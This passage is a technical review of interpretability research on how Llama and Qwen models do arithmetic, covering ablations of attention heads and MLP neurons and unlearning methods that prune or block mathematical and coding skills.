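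This matters for the Qwen models because Bair and colleagues report no results on bare sums for them. The largest loss in the first table, 60.5 points in Qwen 2.5 7B, is one of the hardest to interpret. Four of the five heads on the published list for that model are in its first two layers, whereas the Llama arithmetic heads are in the middle layers. One of the four, L0H25, is also on the list of heads that matter for rhyming. Removing these heads may damage an ability more general than calculation that the four benchmarks don't need.

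Five heads may also amount to fewer than five separate components. In all six models, neighbouring heads in a layer form groups that share the weights for extracting information from a position, and the heads in a group differ only in how they select positions to attend to. Bair and colleagues found that heads on a list sometimes come from the same group, as do three of the five GSM8K heads in Qwen 2.5 3B and three of the five bare-sum heads in Llama 3.2 1B. They suggest that several heads may be using the same extracted information in parallel.

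### Heads that damage almost everything

The small general losses above apply to lists from which Bair and colleagues had already filtered out the universal heads, which they studied separately. These exist in all three Llama models and in two of the three Qwen models. They sit in the first two layers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the accuracies in per cent are:

| | Bare sums | GSM8K | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
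| Intact | 85.3 | 78.5 | 68.0 | 79.3 |
| Five maths heads off | 25.1 | 37.8 | 67.5 | 78.5 |
| L1H29 off | 0.0 | 1.2 | 23.2 | 30.0 |
| L1H31 off | 0.0 | 1.3 | 67.8 | 31.5 |

Ablating L1H29 leaves the model with no correct answers on sums, so the head would rank as the model's best arithmetic head if sums were the only test. But the ablation also lowers MMLU accuracy below the 25% expected from random guessing, and scores on most other tests fall too.

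The model also fails differently. With the maths heads off, it still produces answers, though many are wrong. Removing L1H29 often makes it repeat one sentence of its working over and over on GSM8K. On multiple-choice tests, including the bare sums, it then gives every option an extremely low probability. The model has stopped answering questions in this state, so a sum scored as wrong is not evidence about its ability to add.

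Ablating L1H31 destroys performance on sums and GSM8K just as completely, but lowers the MMLU score by only 0.2 points. HellaSwag, however, falls from 79.3% to 31.5%, so the damage isn't limited to arithmetic. Because selectivity is always relative to the tests chosen, a researcher who had used only MMLU to check general ability would have called L1H31 an almost perfectly selective arithmetic head.

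"Universal" is also a slight overstatement. By Bair and colleagues' measures, the model produces rhymes and swear words as well without L1H29 as with it. These tasks need only a short list of suitable words, so they may not depend on whatever the head contributes to reading a question and working through it.

Little is known about what universal heads do. Bair and colleagues looked at the attention patterns of those in Llama 3.1 8B and found that L0H31 attends almost entirely to the marker that opens every text. Models commonly put surplus attention on this marker, which carries no information about the question, and L0H31 may help set up that pattern. Consistent with this, when Mamidanna and colleagues restricted which positions each token could attend to in Llama 3 8B, they had to keep the opening marker available because removing attention to it ruined the model's performance. A head that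 helps set up this pattern would affect arithmetic even if it had no role specific to numbers.

### One head per number

The roles of the two strong maths heads are much clearer. L16H21 attends to the first operand and L15H13 to the second. In Llama 3 8B, Nikankin and colleagues found a third head, L2H2, that attends to the operator. These three heads are in the circuits for all four operations, while most of the others are in only one or two.

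A head's attention pattern shows which position it reads from, but not what information it copies. The second operand comes after the first operand and the operator, so by layer 15 the vector at its position could already contain information about all three. In "226 − 68 =", the vector at 68 might contain part of the result, and L15H13 might be copying that. Nikankin and colleagues tested this by blocking all the earlier attention that could have carried information into the position each head reads from. The circuit worked as well as before, so L15H13 copies only information about 68 from that position.

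Mamidanna and colleagues reached the same conclusion from sums of three numbers. Their cut-down version of Llama 3 8B still works well with only five heads to carry the numbers to the last position. The order in which they removed those five is revealing:

| Heads still on | Accuracy on A + B + C |
|---|---|
| L15H31, L16H1, L15H13, L15H3, L16H21 | 95.5% |
| L16H1, L15H13, L15H3, L16H21 | 93.0% |
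| L15H13, L15H3, L16H21 | 64.5% |
| L15H3, L16H21 | 8.5% |
| L16H21 | 1.5% |

In sums of three numbers, L16H21 and L15H13 again attend to the first and second numbers, and L15H3 attends to the third. With just these three heads, the model gets nearly two thirds of the sums right. Removing L15H13 cuts off information about the second number and lowers accuracy to 8.5%, about what we would expect if the model had the other two numbers and guessed the second.

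The heads' roles are less clearly divided for A + B − C. The model needs eight heads to stay at 95%, and removing L15H3 lowers accuracy by only eight points, so some other head must be able to carry most of the information about the third number. L16H2, one of the eight, also appears in one of Bair and colleagues' lists for GSM8K.

Because the intact model may have routes that this cut-down version lacks, Mamidanna and colleagues also ran the full model and blocked the last position from attending to the rest of the sum, one layer at a time. Blocking layer 15 caused a large drop on every type of sum they tried, and blocking layer 16 did so on all but two. Layer 13 also mattered for sums that begin with A − B.

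The cut-down model reproduces essentially all of the full model's correct answers to "The sum of A and B is", but only 0.5% of them when the same addition is presented as a one-line story about John's and Jane's cookies. Working out from a story that the two numbers should be added evidently uses connections that the cut-down model doesn't have. Ablating L15H13 and L16H21 would therefore impair the calculation step in GSM8K problems but could leave the model's understanding of the story intact.

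### Do the heads fetch numbers or store sums?

If L15H13 and L16H21 only move numbers to the last position, ablating them prevents the calculation but leaves the components that perform it intact. Yu and Ananiadou instead argue that a head such as L17H22 in Llama-7B stores the parameters for memorised one-digit sums, like 5 + 2 = 7, and that longer sums fail when it is ablated because they are built from these. If they are right, ablating the head removes part of the model's ability to do arithmetic.

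The first of two main pieces of evidence is that head L17H22 matters about equally for short and long numbers. Without it, the model loses 46.5% of its correct answers on one-digit additions, 58.4% on two-digit ones and 52.5% on three-digit ones. If removing the head damaged only a procedure needed for long sums, accuracy on one-digit sums should not have dropped.

When L17H22 is removed, Llama-7B loses 57.1% of the digits that involve a carry and 59.2% of those that need only a memorised sum. The model writes one digit at a time. In 15 + 32, the first digit of the answer needs only 1 + 3 = 4, but in 15 + 37 it is 5, because the model has to carry a one from the other column. If L17H22 handled carrying, the loss should be much larger for digits that involve a carry.

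Both results are good evidence that L17H22 isn't specialised for carrying, but a head that fetched an operand would produce the same results. A model that doesn't receive the 5 can't compute 5 + 2, 15 + 32 or 15 + 37, and there is no reason for it to do much better on one than on another. The late neurons that raise the score of "8" also become much less active when L17H22 is off, but this would happen whether the head held the sum or delivered a number those neurons depend on.

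The structure of attention also makes it doubtful that a head could hold a table of sums. A head takes a weighted average of what it extracts from each position, so the 3 in "3 + 5" contributes the same vector whether the other number is 5 or 6, and only its weight can change. A table needs an entry for each pair of numbers, which requires a component that responds to the combination. MLP neurons can do that because they apply a nonlinear function to one vector that encodes both numbers.

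This argument has two gaps. First, the position of the second number may already contain information about the first, so a head reading only that position could receive both. Nikankin and colleagues' blocking test rules this out for the main heads of Llama 3 8B, but not for Llama-7B. Second, if a model represented numbers as points along a line, adding the vectors for 3 and 5 would already be a rough form of addition, without a table.

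The difference between operations is the best evidence for Yu and Ananiadou's reading, though they treat it as a separate finding. A head that only delivered the first number should be as necessary for 48 / 2 as for 48 + 2, but ablating L17H22 lowers accuracy by 53.9 points on addition and only 3.2 on division. Something about this head is therefore specific to addition and subtraction.

That is still not the same as storing sums. Each head transforms what it copies, and addition may need different features of a number than division does, such as its last digit rather than its factors. L17H22 could supply the features needed for addition, while L14H19 supplies those needed for division. Or division may have backup heads that copy the same number. Knowing which tokens L17H22 attends to would help, but Yu and Ananiadou give no attention pattern for it.

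Zhang and colleagues' results on LLaMA2-7B, a close relative with the same number of layers and heads, suggest that the heads fetch the inputs to the calculation. Alongside the operand heads L13H11 and L12H22, they found heads such as L14H2 and L11H8 that attend mainly to the operator. They also compared the vector entering each MLP layer at the last position with the model's stored vectors for the numbers. This vector barely resembles either operand up to layer 12, but the resemblance rises sharply between layers 12 and 17, where the strong heads are. From layer 17 onwards, the MLP layers start to push the vector towards the right answer and away from other numbers. For "4 + 3 =", the MLP layers most strongly favour 3 in layer 17, 4 in layer 19, and 7 only from layer 22.

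A patching experiment could separate the two readings for a given head. For example, one could run the model on "3 + 4 =" but replace the output of L17H22 with its output on "5 + 1 =". The answer should move towards 9 (5 + 4) if the head carries the first number, and towards 6 (5 + 1) if it supplies the stored sum.

There is already strong evidence that the attention heads in Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B fetch the numbers in a problem rather than store sums. Two heads each read one number and copy no information about the other, and when there is a third number, a third head reads it. It is unclear whether L17H22 in Llama-7B also fetches numbers, although the published evidence gives little support for stored sums.

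Zeroing the arithmetic heads of a Llama 3 model probably leaves most of its ability to calculate intact. The heads are a tiny part of the model. Zhang and colleagues count 67 million parameters in 32 heads of LLaMA2-7B, so five heads hold about 10 million, or 0.15% of the total. Zeroing heads also leaves the weights of all the MLP layers unchanged.

The ablation also lets some information about the inputs through. Llama 3.1 8B still gets 25.1% of bare sums right with its five maths heads off. Guessing can't explain much of this, since the model scores zero on the same test when L1H29 is off. Even a memorised answer requires information about both operands at the last position, so other heads must still be delivering the numbers for many of those sums.

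## What happens when individual neurons are removed

Ablating neurons in the MLP layers interferes with the calculation itself, while ablating attention heads mostly cuts off its inputs. Models also have far more neurons than heads. Llama 3 8B, for example, has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or about 459,000 in total.

### How a neuron raises the score of an answer

A neuron in Llama 3 consists of three learned vectors, g, u and v. The first two determine its activation. If h is the vector that enters the MLP layer at the current position, then

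activation = SiLU(g · h) × (u · h)

where SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. The neuron then adds its fixed vector, v, multiplied by the activation, to the residual stream.

The model scores each token by comparing the final vector with that token's stored vector, so the neuron's direct effect on the score of a token t is roughly

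change in score = activation × (v · stored vector of t)

This is approximate because the model rescales the final vector before the comparison, and the neuron's output may change what later layers compute.

Comparing v with every stored vector shows which tokens a neuron makes more likely. Yu and Ananiadou did this for neuron 3696 in layer 28 of Llama-7B. Its top tokens include "8", "eight", "VIII" and the French, German and Italian words for eight. On "3+5=", its activation is 6.21 and it raises the log-probability of "8" by 0.82, which more than doubles the probability. When head L17H22 is turned off, the activation falls to 0.95 and the neuron has little effect.

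### The bag of heuristics

Most neurons that affect sums are less specific than this one. Nikankin and colleagues patched the neurons in the middle and late layers of Llama 3 8B one at a time, using activations from a different sum, and found that very few had a large effect on the answer. For each operation, they took the 200 neurons with the largest effect in each of 16 layers and plotted each neuron's activation against the two operands. Many of the plots showed simple patterns. A neuron in layer 24 is most active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. One in layer 29 is more active for results divisible by 8, such as 192 and 384. Another, in layer 17, is active when both operands leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5.

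Nikankin and colleagues call each such pattern a heuristic. Each neuron raises the scores of many numbers slightly, and the right answer wins because it gets a contribution from more of them than any other number does. This is the "bag of heuristics" account. Suppose that four neurons are active for 226 − 68 and add these invented amounts to the scores of four possible answers:

| The neuron is active when | 148 | 157 | 158 | 168 |
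|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the result is between 150 and 180 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| B: the result ends in 8 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| C: the tens digit of the result is 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| D: the result is even | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 8 | 7 |

The correct answer is 158. If we remove C, the score for 158 drops to 6 while the score for 168 stays at 7, so the model outputs 168, which is wrong in the tens digit. Removing B or D leaves 158 ahead by one point. Removing A increases 158's lead to two points, because A added more to 168's score than to 158's.

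Neuron A can detect that a result lies between 150 and 180 before the model has worked the result out, because it needs only a rough difference between the operands. Neuron B needs only their last digits. None of the four neurons computes 158 on its own, but 158 is the only number that fits all four patterns.

Nikankin and colleagues labeled neurons automatically by comparing the sums that each neuron contributed to most with the sums that fit a given pattern. A neuron got the pattern's label if at least about 60% of them matched. With a long list of candidate patterns, 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation got at least one label. However, the threshold is lenient for broad patterns. Half of all sums have an even first operand, so a neuron that doesn't respond to whether numbers are even would still match that pattern about 50% of the time by chance. For a pattern such as "the result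 ends in 8", chance would give only 10%, so a 60% match is much more convincing.

### Removing heuristics from Llama 3 8B

Nikankin and colleagues first tested whether the top neurons were enough for arithmetic. They kept the top 200 neurons in each middle and late layer, about 1.5% of the total, and replaced the activations of the others with their averages. The resulting circuit reproduced most of the model's performance on all four operations.

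They then removed the neurons for one heuristic at a time, by setting their activations to zero, and tested the model on 100 sums that fit the heuristic and 100 that didn't. Accuracy on the matching sums fell from 95% by an average of 29 points, a larger drop than on the other sums. The drop is modest because several heuristics contribute to every answer, as in the table above, and because some neurons aren't active on every sum that fits their heuristic.

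In an experiment meant to disrupt individual sums more severely, neurons were chosen separately for each sum. The operands and the correct answer determined which heuristics applied, and the neurons that best matched those heuristics were zeroed. This lowered accuracy far more than zeroing the same number of neurons from heuristics that didn't apply. In Pythia 6.9B, removing 25 of the matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero on sums the model had previously got right.

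The Pythia result also held for earlier versions of the model saved during training, starting with the first that could do arithmetic reasonably well. Nikankin and colleagues found no sign that the model had first used some other method and later replaced it with heuristics.

### Choosing neurons for each sum

Yu and Ananiadou had already chosen neurons separately for each sum in Llama-7B. For every one-digit addition and subtraction, they ranked the neurons by how much less each one raised the log-probability of the answer when L17H22 was off. They then tried two ablations in layers 17 to 31, one that switched off only the top neurons and one that switched off all the others. The figures are the percentage of accuracy lost:

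| Neurons chosen for each sum | Only these off | All other deep neurons off |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 100 | 3.9 |
| 50 | 96.0 | 7.8 |
| 30 | 89.5 | 13.2 |
| 20 | 86.8 | 18.4 |
| 10 | 68.4 | 38.2 |

These layers contain about 165,000 neurons. Removing just these 99 reduces accuracy on these sums to zero, while removing all the others does almost no harm.

The 99 neurons for 3 + 5 are not the same as the 99 for 2 + 4, and the method selects them because they raise the score of the model's answer. The results therefore don't show that one-digit arithmetic as a whole depends on 99 neurons. Many of the neurons encode the answer, like the neuron for "8", "eight" and "VIII". Switching those off may prevent the model from writing "8" for any reason, even to say how many legs a spider has. Yu and Ananiadou didn't test questions of this kind, so the model could still have added 3 and 5 correctly but been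 unable to write the result.

The last column has a similar problem. Turning off all other deep neurons also removes most of those that would have favoured "7" or "9", so "8" has fewer competitors. The researchers made the sum easier by using the answer to choose which neurons to keep.

The results were also weaker in cases other than addition and subtraction in Llama-7B. For one-digit division, switching off the top 99 neurons removed 84.6% of accuracy, and switching off the others removed 48.7%. For two-digit subtraction in GPT-J, the figures were 58.4% and 37.5%. In those cases, neurons outside the top 99 must also contribute substantially to the arithmetic.

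Some of the deep neurons also activate each other, which the bag-of-heuristics table leaves out because it only adds scores. On "3+5=", a neuron in layer 19 that promotes "eight" writes a vector that makes neurons in layers 25 and 28 more active. Across one-digit additions and subtractions, switching off one of the earliest neurons in the top 99 reduced the activations of the important neurons by 15.8%. The reduction was less than 2% for division and for GPT-J, so this effect is not general to arithmetic neurons.

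### Neurons that help the model read numbers

Yu and Ananiadou also examined the first 16 layers of Llama-7B, which process the operands before the strong arithmetic heads copy them to the last position. Most neurons there look meaningless at first. For example, the vector of neuron 4072 in layer 12 resembles the stored vectors of "rd" and "quarters". After the attention heads in layer 15 transform it as they copy it, it resembles "three", "III" and "triple".

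The researchers applied these transformations to all 176,128 neurons in the 16 layers and found 1,953 for which at least two of the 50 closest tokens were related to numbers or operations. Switching them all off removed 53.9% of accuracy on one-digit addition and subtraction, while switching off as many random neurons from the same layers removed only 2.6%. Switching off just the 510 neurons that met a stricter criterion still removed 43.4%. For division, switching off a longer list of 10,426 neurons removed 82.1% of accuracy, compared with 5.1% for the same number of random neurons.

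This is better evidence than the 99 deep neurons in one respect, because the list is the same for every sum and the researchers compiled it without using any answers. But the criterion selects neurons related to numbers in general, so the model may also need them to understand a date or a price. In Llama 3 8B, Nikankin and colleagues found neurons in the first MLP layer that are active for particular kinds of number, such as those above 100 or ending in 8. About 1% of that layer was enough for arithmetic. These neurons process each number before any head has combined it with the other, so they can't be calculating the sum.

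Yu and Ananiadou also pruned the deep layers permanently. For all one-digit problems in the four operations, they listed the 500 most important neurons per problem. They kept every neuron on any of these lists, about 5% of the deep neurons, and deleted the rest. They then trained a small addition to the weights of layer 9 (a method called LoRA) on two-digit problems, some with negative answers. Accuracy on new problems of this kind was:

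| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 62.9% |
| Trained, all neurons kept | 89.3% |
| Trained, selected 5% of deep neurons kept | 82.3% |
| Trained, random 5% of deep neurons kept | 17.1% |

The selected neurons are much more useful for arithmetic than random ones, even on longer numbers than those used to select them. Because the pruned model also had training, we can't tell from the 82.3% how well those neurons worked on their own before that training. Yu and Ananiadou didn't try the reverse, deleting the selected 5% and keeping everything else, which is what someone trying to disable arithmetic would do.

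### One set of neurons for all additions

Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest test of that kind so far in *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*. They patched each neuron in layers 16 to 31 of Llama 3 8B, averaged its effect over many additions, and kept the 320 with the largest average effects as a fixed set. Zeroing this set lowered addition accuracy from 92.0% to 0.3%, while zeroing 320 random neurons left it at 92.1%, averaged over three draws.

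This ablation doesn't require knowing the answer in advance, because it removes the same 320 neurons for every sum. Removing them, 0.14% of the neurons in the layers searched, disables additions with results up to 999. Since so few neurons are enough to ruin nearly all of these sums, many of them must each contribute to a large share of the sums. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each neuron handles only a small group of sums.

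The random control is weak because most neurons have no measurable effect on a given task, so random sets will nearly always look harmless. The search also compared pairs of sums with different answers, so it would pick up any late neuron that helps the model write a particular number, even if the number wasn't calculated. Asking the ablated model to copy "136" from the prompt would help show whether the removed neurons are specific to arithmetic, but Du and colleagues don't report such a test. Stolfo and colleagues found that the late MLP layers in GPT-J mattered much less when the model only had to repeat a number, which suggests that those layers do more than write numbers. But GPT-J is a different model, and they patched whole layers rather than individual neurons.

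### Steering the model to a chosen wrong answer

Du and colleagues then tried to make the model give a particular wrong answer. They should have some control over which wrong answer it gives if neurons have specific roles, but the answer would be hard to predict if zeroing neurons simply damaged the model.

To find these roles, they trained a linear classifier to read each digit of the result from the activations of the 320 neurons. It was more than 90% accurate, and its weights gave a ranking of the neurons for every digit. To turn 120 + 16 = 136 into 137, for example, they did the following:

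1. Set the 50 most important neurons for "ends in 6" to zero.
2. Set the 50 most important neurons for "ends in 7" to their average activation on sums whose result ends in 7.

Averaged over all pairs of digits, the last digit changed as intended in 81.4% of cases. Picking one of the nine other digits at random would succeed 11% of the time. The success rate was 68.1% for the tens digit. For the hundreds digit it was only 39.0%, even with 100 neurons. Results below 200 almost never changed as intended, but excluding them raised the rate to only about 48%. Steering the last digit worked less well in Llama 3.2 3B (49.4%) and Llama 3 70B (42.3%). For subtraction in the 8B model, the success rate was 61.4% with 150 neurons.

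These neurons therefore carry information about specific digits, and the later layers use it. The intact model got the last digit wrong in 388 cases, and using the same method to steer it towards the right digit corrected 213 of them.

*Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) changed single digits of a model's answers by swapping the activations of much larger groups of neurons between sums. When the model was given 347 + 231 (578) but its neurons for the units digit were given their activations from 261 + 512 (773), it output 573. Across 200 additions without carrying, swaps in Llama 3 8B changed only the intended digit in 51% of cases for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds.

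On average, 60.3% of the neurons in a layer belonged to one of these groups, compared with the 0.14% that Du and colleagues needed. The difference is probably because Baeumel and colleagues included every neuron whose activation varied enough with the digits in one position, while Du and colleagues included only those whose replacement changed the answer most. A neuron can be sensitive to a digit without much affecting the output, so the 60.3% is not an estimate of how many neurons someone would have to remove.

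### Digits on a circle

In Du and colleagues' experiment, changing a final 9 to a 0 worked 99.4% of the time, but changing a 9 to a 4 worked only 21.9% of the time. When the starting digit was 0, the hardest targets were 4 and 5. These results make more sense if the model places the ten digits around a circle, where 9 is next to 0 and opposite 4, than if it has an independent detector for each digit. With independent detectors, 9 should be no closer to 0 than to 4.

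*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that the activations of the most important neurons for a + b resemble waves that repeat at regular intervals as the sum grows. The more important the neuron, the better the wave fits. About 4,600 neurons, 1% of the total, were enough for 80% success on addition when all the others were replaced by their average activations. Removing certain neurons widened the gap between the scores of right and wrong answers but lowered overall accuracy. The paper's suggested explanation is that some removals help a few sums a great deal and do nothing for others.

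Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found 28 neurons that help compute sums in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons. The 28 neurons fall into clusters, each of which computes the sum for one period, such as 2, 5 or 10. Later layers process the sum further, so these neurons don't produce the answer alone.

The wave and heuristic accounts overlap, since a neuron that is active when the result ends in 8 also has an activation that repeats every 10. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use such periodic features but regard them as only part of the mechanism. When Du and colleagues applied the earlier labelling method to their 320 neurons, only 66 matched a pattern. This doesn't refute the 91%, because they looked only for single digits of the result, a much shorter and stricter list than the original. But it does suggest that "active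 when the result ends in 8" is too simple a description of what most of these neurons do.

Addition should be easier to remove if the wave account is right, because a neuron that tracks the last digit contributes to every sum, while one that detects results between 150 and 180 contributes to few. This would explain how removing so few neurons can disable addition altogether.

### The same sum in symbols, stories and code

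The experiments described so far used only bare expressions. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested whether a model uses the same neurons when the same calculation appears in a one-step word problem or a piece of Python code. For each of three Llama 3 models, they ranked the neurons in the late layers separately for each format and kept those near the top in all three formats. In the 8B model, each shared set contains 733 to 803 neurons, depending on the operation.

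The researchers first kept only the shared neurons in layers 16 and above, replacing the other neurons' activations with their averages. In a second test, they replaced only the shared neurons' activations. Each test used an equal number of random neurons as a control. Keeping 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer restored nearly all performance on addition and subtraction. Multiplication and division improved more gradually and needed more neurons. When only the shared neurons were replaced, performance fell quickly in all three formats, while replacing random neurons had little effect.

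"Performance" here is the right answer's score divided by the highest score, the measure Nikankin and colleagues used. If the right answer scores 14 and a wrong one scores 15, performance is 0.93 even though the model gets the sum wrong. So high performance is weaker evidence of correct arithmetic than high accuracy, but a large fall means the right answer now scores well below the highest-scoring one.

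Models are often better at a calculation in one format than in another. Llama 3 8B gets 96.9% of multiplications right as Python code, 75.4% in symbols and 65.3% as stories. Naganna and colleagues took problems that the model got right as code or as a story but wrong in symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80–85% of the failed multiplications. Copying activations from random neurons corrected almost none.

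They conclude that the failures occur because the same neurons are in a different state, not because the model uses separate neurons for each format. That seems right for the late layers. But the copied activations already contain the answer from the successful run, so the corrected model may only be reading it out. The experiment shows that the same neurons express the answer in both formats, but not that the failed run would have calculated correctly with better inputs.

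This sharing is useful for disabling arithmetic, because neurons found on bare sums should also matter when the sum comes from a story or a program. Rewording a question is therefore unlikely to restore the lost ability. The attention connections appear to differ more between formats, since Mamidanna and colleagues' cut-down model failed on stories.

### Heads or neurons as targets

The best-documented ablation of each kind, in two closely related models, compares as follows:

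| | Five heads, Llama 3.1 8B | 320 neurons, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all heads or neurons | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Test | Bare sums | Additions only |
| Accuracy before and after | 85.3% → 25.1% | 92.0% → 0.3% |
| Points lost on general benchmarks | 1.0 | Not reported |

The heads are the ones Bair and colleagues found on GSM8K, and the neurons are from Du and colleagues. The two ablations remove similar amounts of the model. A neuron in Llama 3 8B has three vectors of 4,096 numbers, so 320 neurons hold about 4 million parameters. Five heads have about 5 million of their own, plus some shared with neighbouring heads. Removing the neurons does more damage, although the two tests are too different for an exact comparison.

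Heads are a better target for disabling all four operations at once, because L16H21 and L15H13 are used in all of them. The neurons are more specialised, but it isn't clear by how much. Nikankin and colleagues compared the top 3,200 neurons for each operation and found an average overlap of 54%, measured as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. This means that two operations share, on average, about 70% of their top neurons. Baeumel and colleagues found overlaps of only 9% to 20% between addition and subtraction, using a different selection method and the top 100 neurons for each digit. On either estimate, an ablation chosen for addition alone would probably leave some of the neurons for division intact.

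There is much less evidence about what else the neurons do than about what else the heads do. Naganna and colleagues write that removing arithmetic neurons leaves many other abilities comparatively unaffected, but they tested only arithmetic, as did Du and colleagues and Nikankin and colleagues.

At least some of the neurons have other uses. The 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found also help Llama 3.1 8B answer questions about months, weekdays and hours. Asked what month is six months after August, the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. When the researchers copied this intermediate state into an ordinary addition prompt, the model gave the predicted sum in more than 60% of cases, a figure that includes some answers exactly 100 too large. Removing these neurons would therefore probably harm the model's answers about dates as well as sums. The searches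 in this section ranked neurons only by their importance for arithmetic, so they could not avoid neurons with other uses. Other methods address this by comparing the importance of weights on mathematical and ordinary text.

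## Removing mathematics by changing the weights

The experiments described so far looked for components with a large effect on sums, and few of them measured what else those components do. Another group of methods compares two collections of text, one that requires the skill and one that doesn't, and removes the parts of the model that matter more for the skill. This doesn't require knowing how the model calculates. These methods belong to machine unlearning, the study of how to make a trained model lose particular data or abilities without retraining it from scratch.

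Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, developed an early version for whole neurons, with computer code as the skill to remove. They measured each neuron's average absolute activation on code and on general text, and scored the neuron by the ratio:

score = average activation on code / (average activation on general text + a tiny constant)

They deleted the 2% of MLP neurons chosen by this score, measured the activations again in the damaged model, and repeated this until no neurons were left. Measuring again helps because other parts of a model sometimes compensate for a deleted one. In OPT 6.7B, the largest of the Meta OPT models they pruned, reducing accuracy on code by about 80% also reduced accuracy on general text by about 20%. When accuracy on code fell by only 35%, accuracy on general text fell by about 5%. In three of four models, deleting MLP neurons worked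 clearly better than deleting units inside the attention heads. Deleting whole heads worked even less well.

### Weights that matter only for mathematics

Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Math Neurosurgery*, applied the same idea to mathematics and to single weights. Their score comes from Wanda, a method for shrinking models by deleting their least important weights:

importance of a weight = |weight| × size of the input it multiplies

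A weight of 0.02 with an input of 50 scores 1, twice as much as a weight of 0.5 with an input of 1. Christ and colleagues used the scores as follows:

1. Run the model on 500 samples from GSM8K and add up each weight's importance.
2. Do the same with 500 samples from RACE, a reading comprehension test, or from MMLU.
3. In each layer, list the top K% of weights for each of the two collections.
4. Set to zero every weight that is on the GSM8K list but not on the other one.

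A weight has the same value in steps 1 and 2, so its importance can differ only if its input does. All the weights that multiply the same input therefore have the same ratio of mathematical to other importance, which makes the method less fine-grained than a list of single weights suggests. Size determines which of these weights reach the final list, because each must be large enough to make the GSM8K list and small enough to miss the other list.

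Christ and colleagues tested five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They tried eight values of K, from 0.01% to 15%, and reported the best for each model, which was 15% for Llama 3.2 1B and 1% for Llama 3.1 8B. In every model, pruning destroyed performance on a sample of 200 GSM8K problems. Scores on RACE and MMLU fell about as much as when the team deleted the same number of weights at random.

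Step 4 is essential because deleting all the top GSM8K weights without filtering made the models fail at everything. In Llama 3.2 1B, filtering reduced the selection from the top 15% of weights to 1.5% with MMLU as the comparison and 1.8% with RACE, so most weights that rank highly on GSM8K also rank highly on ordinary text. That 1.5% is still more than 15 million weights, several times as many as in the 320 neurons whose removal disabled addition in a model about seven times larger.

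With 100 or more samples, lists from two random subsets of the data overlapped by about 95%, making them far more stable than the head rankings from Bair and colleagues' group search. However, the score measures how strongly the inputs activate a weight, not how much accuracy falls without it, so a weight can score high every time and still be unnecessary.

Christ and colleagues also found that the selected weights were spread roughly evenly across the layers, and concluded that models distribute mathematical reasoning throughout their parameters. The even spread is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because step 3 takes the same percentage of weights from every layer. Even if one layer performed most of the mathematical computation, step 3 could select no more than K% of its weights.

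Multiplying the selected weights by 1.1 (or by 1.01 in Llama 3.1 8B), instead of deleting them, raised GSM8K scores by 3 to 6 points and left RACE and MMLU scores about the same. This supports the claim that the weights are involved in mathematics, because general damage can't explain an improvement. But multiplying random weights by the same factor also helped in some models.

It is less clear which ability the pruned models lost. In the one GSM8K example that Christ and colleagues print from Llama 3.2 1B, the pruned model's answer is incoherent, whereas a model that had lost only arithmetic should still write sensible steps with wrong numbers. Its answers to the RACE and MMLU examples remain coherent. GSM8K requires a long written solution, while RACE and MMLU only require choosing an option, so the pruning might have damaged the model's ability to write long solutions instead of its ability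 to calculate. However, scores also fell on MathQA, a set of multiple-choice mathematics problems which they did not use to select the weights. Testing the models on bare sums would help to separate these explanations.

### Blocking a skill instead of removing it

Pruning can fail badly when two skills share neurons. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (Li, Sun and Weng, 2025) applied Pochinkov and Schoots's method to GSM8K and MBPP, a set of short Python programming tasks. The method removed mathematics while keeping most of the coding ability. In the attempt to remove coding and keep mathematics, pruning only 0.01% of the neurons made the output nonsense. Testing only the removal of mathematics would have made the two skills look easy to separate.

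Li and colleagues found individual neurons in Gemma 2B, a small Google model, that respond strongly to programming keywords and also respond to numbers. Deleting such a neuron removes both functions, so the researchers developed two methods that leave the weights unchanged and act while the model is running.

Neuron Adjust changes a neuron's input value, the g · h in the earlier formula, when that value looks typical of the skill to be removed. Li and colleagues first record each neuron's mean and standard deviation on the two skills. When a value v arrives that is more likely under the mathematics distribution than under the coding one, they usually replace it with:

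new value = coding mean − coding s.d. × (v − maths mean) / maths s.d.

Suppose a neuron averages 4 on mathematics, with a standard deviation of 1, and averages 1 on coding, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A value of 5 is one standard deviation above the mathematics mean, so the method replaces it with 0.5, which is one standard deviation below the coding mean. The method flips the sign of the deviation to reverse the information the original value carried about the particular problem. If a value could plausibly have come from either skill, the method changes it only some of the time.

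They applied this to the 0.5% to 3% of neurons whose means differed most, in four models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. Adjusting more neurons removed more mathematical ability and had little effect on MMLU scores, but lowered coding scores slightly.

Their other method, Key Space Detection, gives much cleaner results. It uses the activations of all the neurons in an MLP layer at the last token of a question. Over many GSM8K questions, each neuron has a typical range:

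mean − α × s.d. < activation < mean + α × s.d.

If every neuron in the layer is within its range, the program replaces the model's output with "Your query is not valid." The last MLP layer of Llama 3 8B has 14,336 neurons, and just one outside its range lets a question through, so α has to be large. With α at 15, the ranges covered nearly all the GSM8K questions. They covered no coding questions until α exceeded 20, so any value between 15 and 20 separated the two sets almost perfectly.

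In Llama 3 70B, Li and colleagues blocked mathematics and coding together. The GSM8K score fell from 47.5% to 8.1% and the MBPP score from 61.1% to 0.5%, while the MMLU score barely changed, from 64.9% to 64.8%. None of the head or neuron ablations described so far is as selective.

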